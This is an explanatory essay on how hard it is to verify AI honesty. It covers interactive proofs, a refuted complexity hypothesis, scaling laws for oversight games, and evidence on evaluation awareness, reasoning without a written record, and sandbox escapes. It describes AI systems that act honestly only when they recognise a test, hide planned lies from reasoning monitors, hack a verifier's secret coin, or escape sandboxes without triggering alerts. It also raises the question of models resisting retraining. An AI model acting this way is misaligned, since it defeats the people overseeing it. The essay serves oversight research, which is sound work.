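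A cleverer deceiver or a faster computer can't improve these odds. But guessing is free, so the verifier still has to limit the number of attempts or charge for them. (The honest prover may actually do more computing than the deceiver, because it has to tell the graphs apart.)

The proof also assumes that the coin is random and stays secret. A deceiver that breaks into the verifier's computer and reads the coin flips will pass every time. So an AI system could beat the test by hacking, even though no skill with graphs would help.

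In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE, the large class that perfect debaters can settle, has an interactive proof with a single prover. However, the honest prover may need more computing power than anyone has. These proofs also work only for claims with an exact mathematical form. Nobody knows, for example, how to shuffle two contracts so that only someone who knows which one is fair can tell them apart.

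### When a hard problem turns out to be easier

Many other tests rely on a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their cost gap lasts only until someone finds a fast method, and experts can be wrong about whether one exists.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. A solver has to set each of *n* variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

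In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows roughly like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which eventually falls below *cn* for every positive constant *c*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, such as finding a large set of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. Those arguments no longer hold, though some of their conclusions may still be true.

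The refutation doesn't make any real 3-SAT problem faster to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use. The hypothesis described how solving time grows as problems get larger without limit, so it never determined how long a problem of a particular size takes to solve.

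Still, the refutation is a reason to trust similar assumptions less. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier on why people believed several such conjectures. For each, one reason it lists is that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, though it notes that this is "not mathematical evidence". Decades of failed attempts by people are weaker evidence now that AI can search for methods too.

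Some cryptography in everyday use has also turned out to be weaker than people thought. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Because they named no algorithms and withheld their methods, outsiders can't yet tell which attacks have become easier, or by how much.

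A failed assumption matters to a test only if the test depends on it. For example, the guarantee of the 2023 debate protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so a faster algorithm can't break it. It can even help the honest side. If a deceiver hides an error behind the difficulty of factoring a number, an honest debater who learns to factor that number can find the error.

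### Which side gains more from progress

If the verifier is an AI model, it may improve along with the deceiver. The gap then depends on which of them gains more from the same increase in general ability.

Engels, Baek and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), using four games between a guard, which tries to catch or contain deception, and an opponent called Houdini. In Mafia, one Houdini hides among five villagers, who discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to remove. In the debate game, two Houdinis argue opposite sides of a question and the guard judges. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the guard inspects the code. In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

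The researchers had up to 14 models play each other and rated each model separately as guard and as Houdini. The ratings use chess's Elo system, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and fitted lines to them.

| Game | Effect of more general ability on Houdini | Effect on the guard | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
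|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improves | Improves more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Little change | Improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improves | Improves less | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Little change | Improves | 9.4% |

The debaters' rating probably stayed flat because greater ability helped both sides. The 51.7% for debate is only slightly above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

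The last column estimates the success of nested oversight rather than reporting games that anyone played. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. Adding a step makes each check easier, but it also creates another chance to fail, because every check has to succeed.

Their formula shows when extra steps help. Suppose the target is 400 points stronger than the first guard, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The chance that every check succeeds is:

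| Steps | Guard and Houdini equally matched at equal ability | Guard 400 points ahead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Extra steps only make failure more likely in the even game, while two steps work best in the game that favours the guard. Nested oversight can therefore only extend an advantage that the guard already has.

The estimates for the four games are uncertain because they are for a 400-point gap, and the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest guards. The estimate of 10% success for oversight depends on the fitted lines continuing well beyond what the researchers observed.

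That game also shows why a steeper line for Houdini doesn't necessarily mean better deception. Stronger models were better at writing flaws that worked, but the guard was no less likely to spot a working flaw when a stronger model wrote it. The published rules don't penalise a guard for flagging honest code, so the results don't show how often a good guard would reject honest code.

The success rates are poor forecasts for today's models, since all the models tested date from April 2025 or earlier and the Houdinis were prompted to deceive. But a verifier could repeat the method with current models and choose tests in which AI progress helps guards at least as much as it helps deceivers.

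### Tests that a model recognises

A more capable deceiver may also get better at noticing when someone is testing it. It can then behave honestly during the test and deceive at other times.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in which the model considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Traps can still work if the model is just as suspicious during ordinary work, because it then can't tell tests from real use, and any good behaviour caused by suspicion will carry over. They fail when the model is much more suspicious in tests than elsewhere.

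Suppose one task in a hundred is a trap that always catches a deceiver, and the traps look exactly like real tasks. The deceiver has 99 chances to gain for every trap, so to deter it, the loss from getting caught has to be more than 99 times the gain from one successful deception. Now suppose the deceiver recognises nine traps out of ten and never mistakes a real task for a trap. It then meets one unrecognised trap for every 990 real tasks, so the loss has to be more than 990 times the gain.

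A person might lose a job, while a model might be retrained or withdrawn from use. It isn't clear how strongly a given model would act to avoid being retrained or withdrawn.

Good test results are also harder to interpret when a model can recognise evaluations. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI advised reading the results alongside evidence that the model recognises evaluations. It also clarified which tests it had built after training, and which the model therefore couldn't have practised on during training.

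### Reasoning that leaves no record

Researchers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. The same text can expose a planned lie. If a model has to write out what each answer would be if its lie were true, a monitor may read the plan. An honest model doesn't face that risk, and neither does a deceptive model that can work out the lie without writing anything.

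*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the UK institute, found that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported some of the measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved contest mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only solved problems that would take at most six minutes.

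Another group tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task would take a person if the model, without written reasoning, completes it half the time. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the model did so well on the tasks that the group could no longer measure its limit precisely. Using data up to April 2026, the group had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

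These results show how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning, but they don't show how often it uses this ability to deceive. According to 凤凰网, recent models can also leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

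OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what causes these changes. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Later training by trial and error, or on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, although it calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies. If that is right, a deceiver's risk of exposure will fall as models improve, even if nobody trains them to hide anything.

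A monitor can still watch a model's actions. In another of the institute's experiments, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without an alert 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models escaped without an alert in less than 15% of their attempts. The monitor did catch nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.
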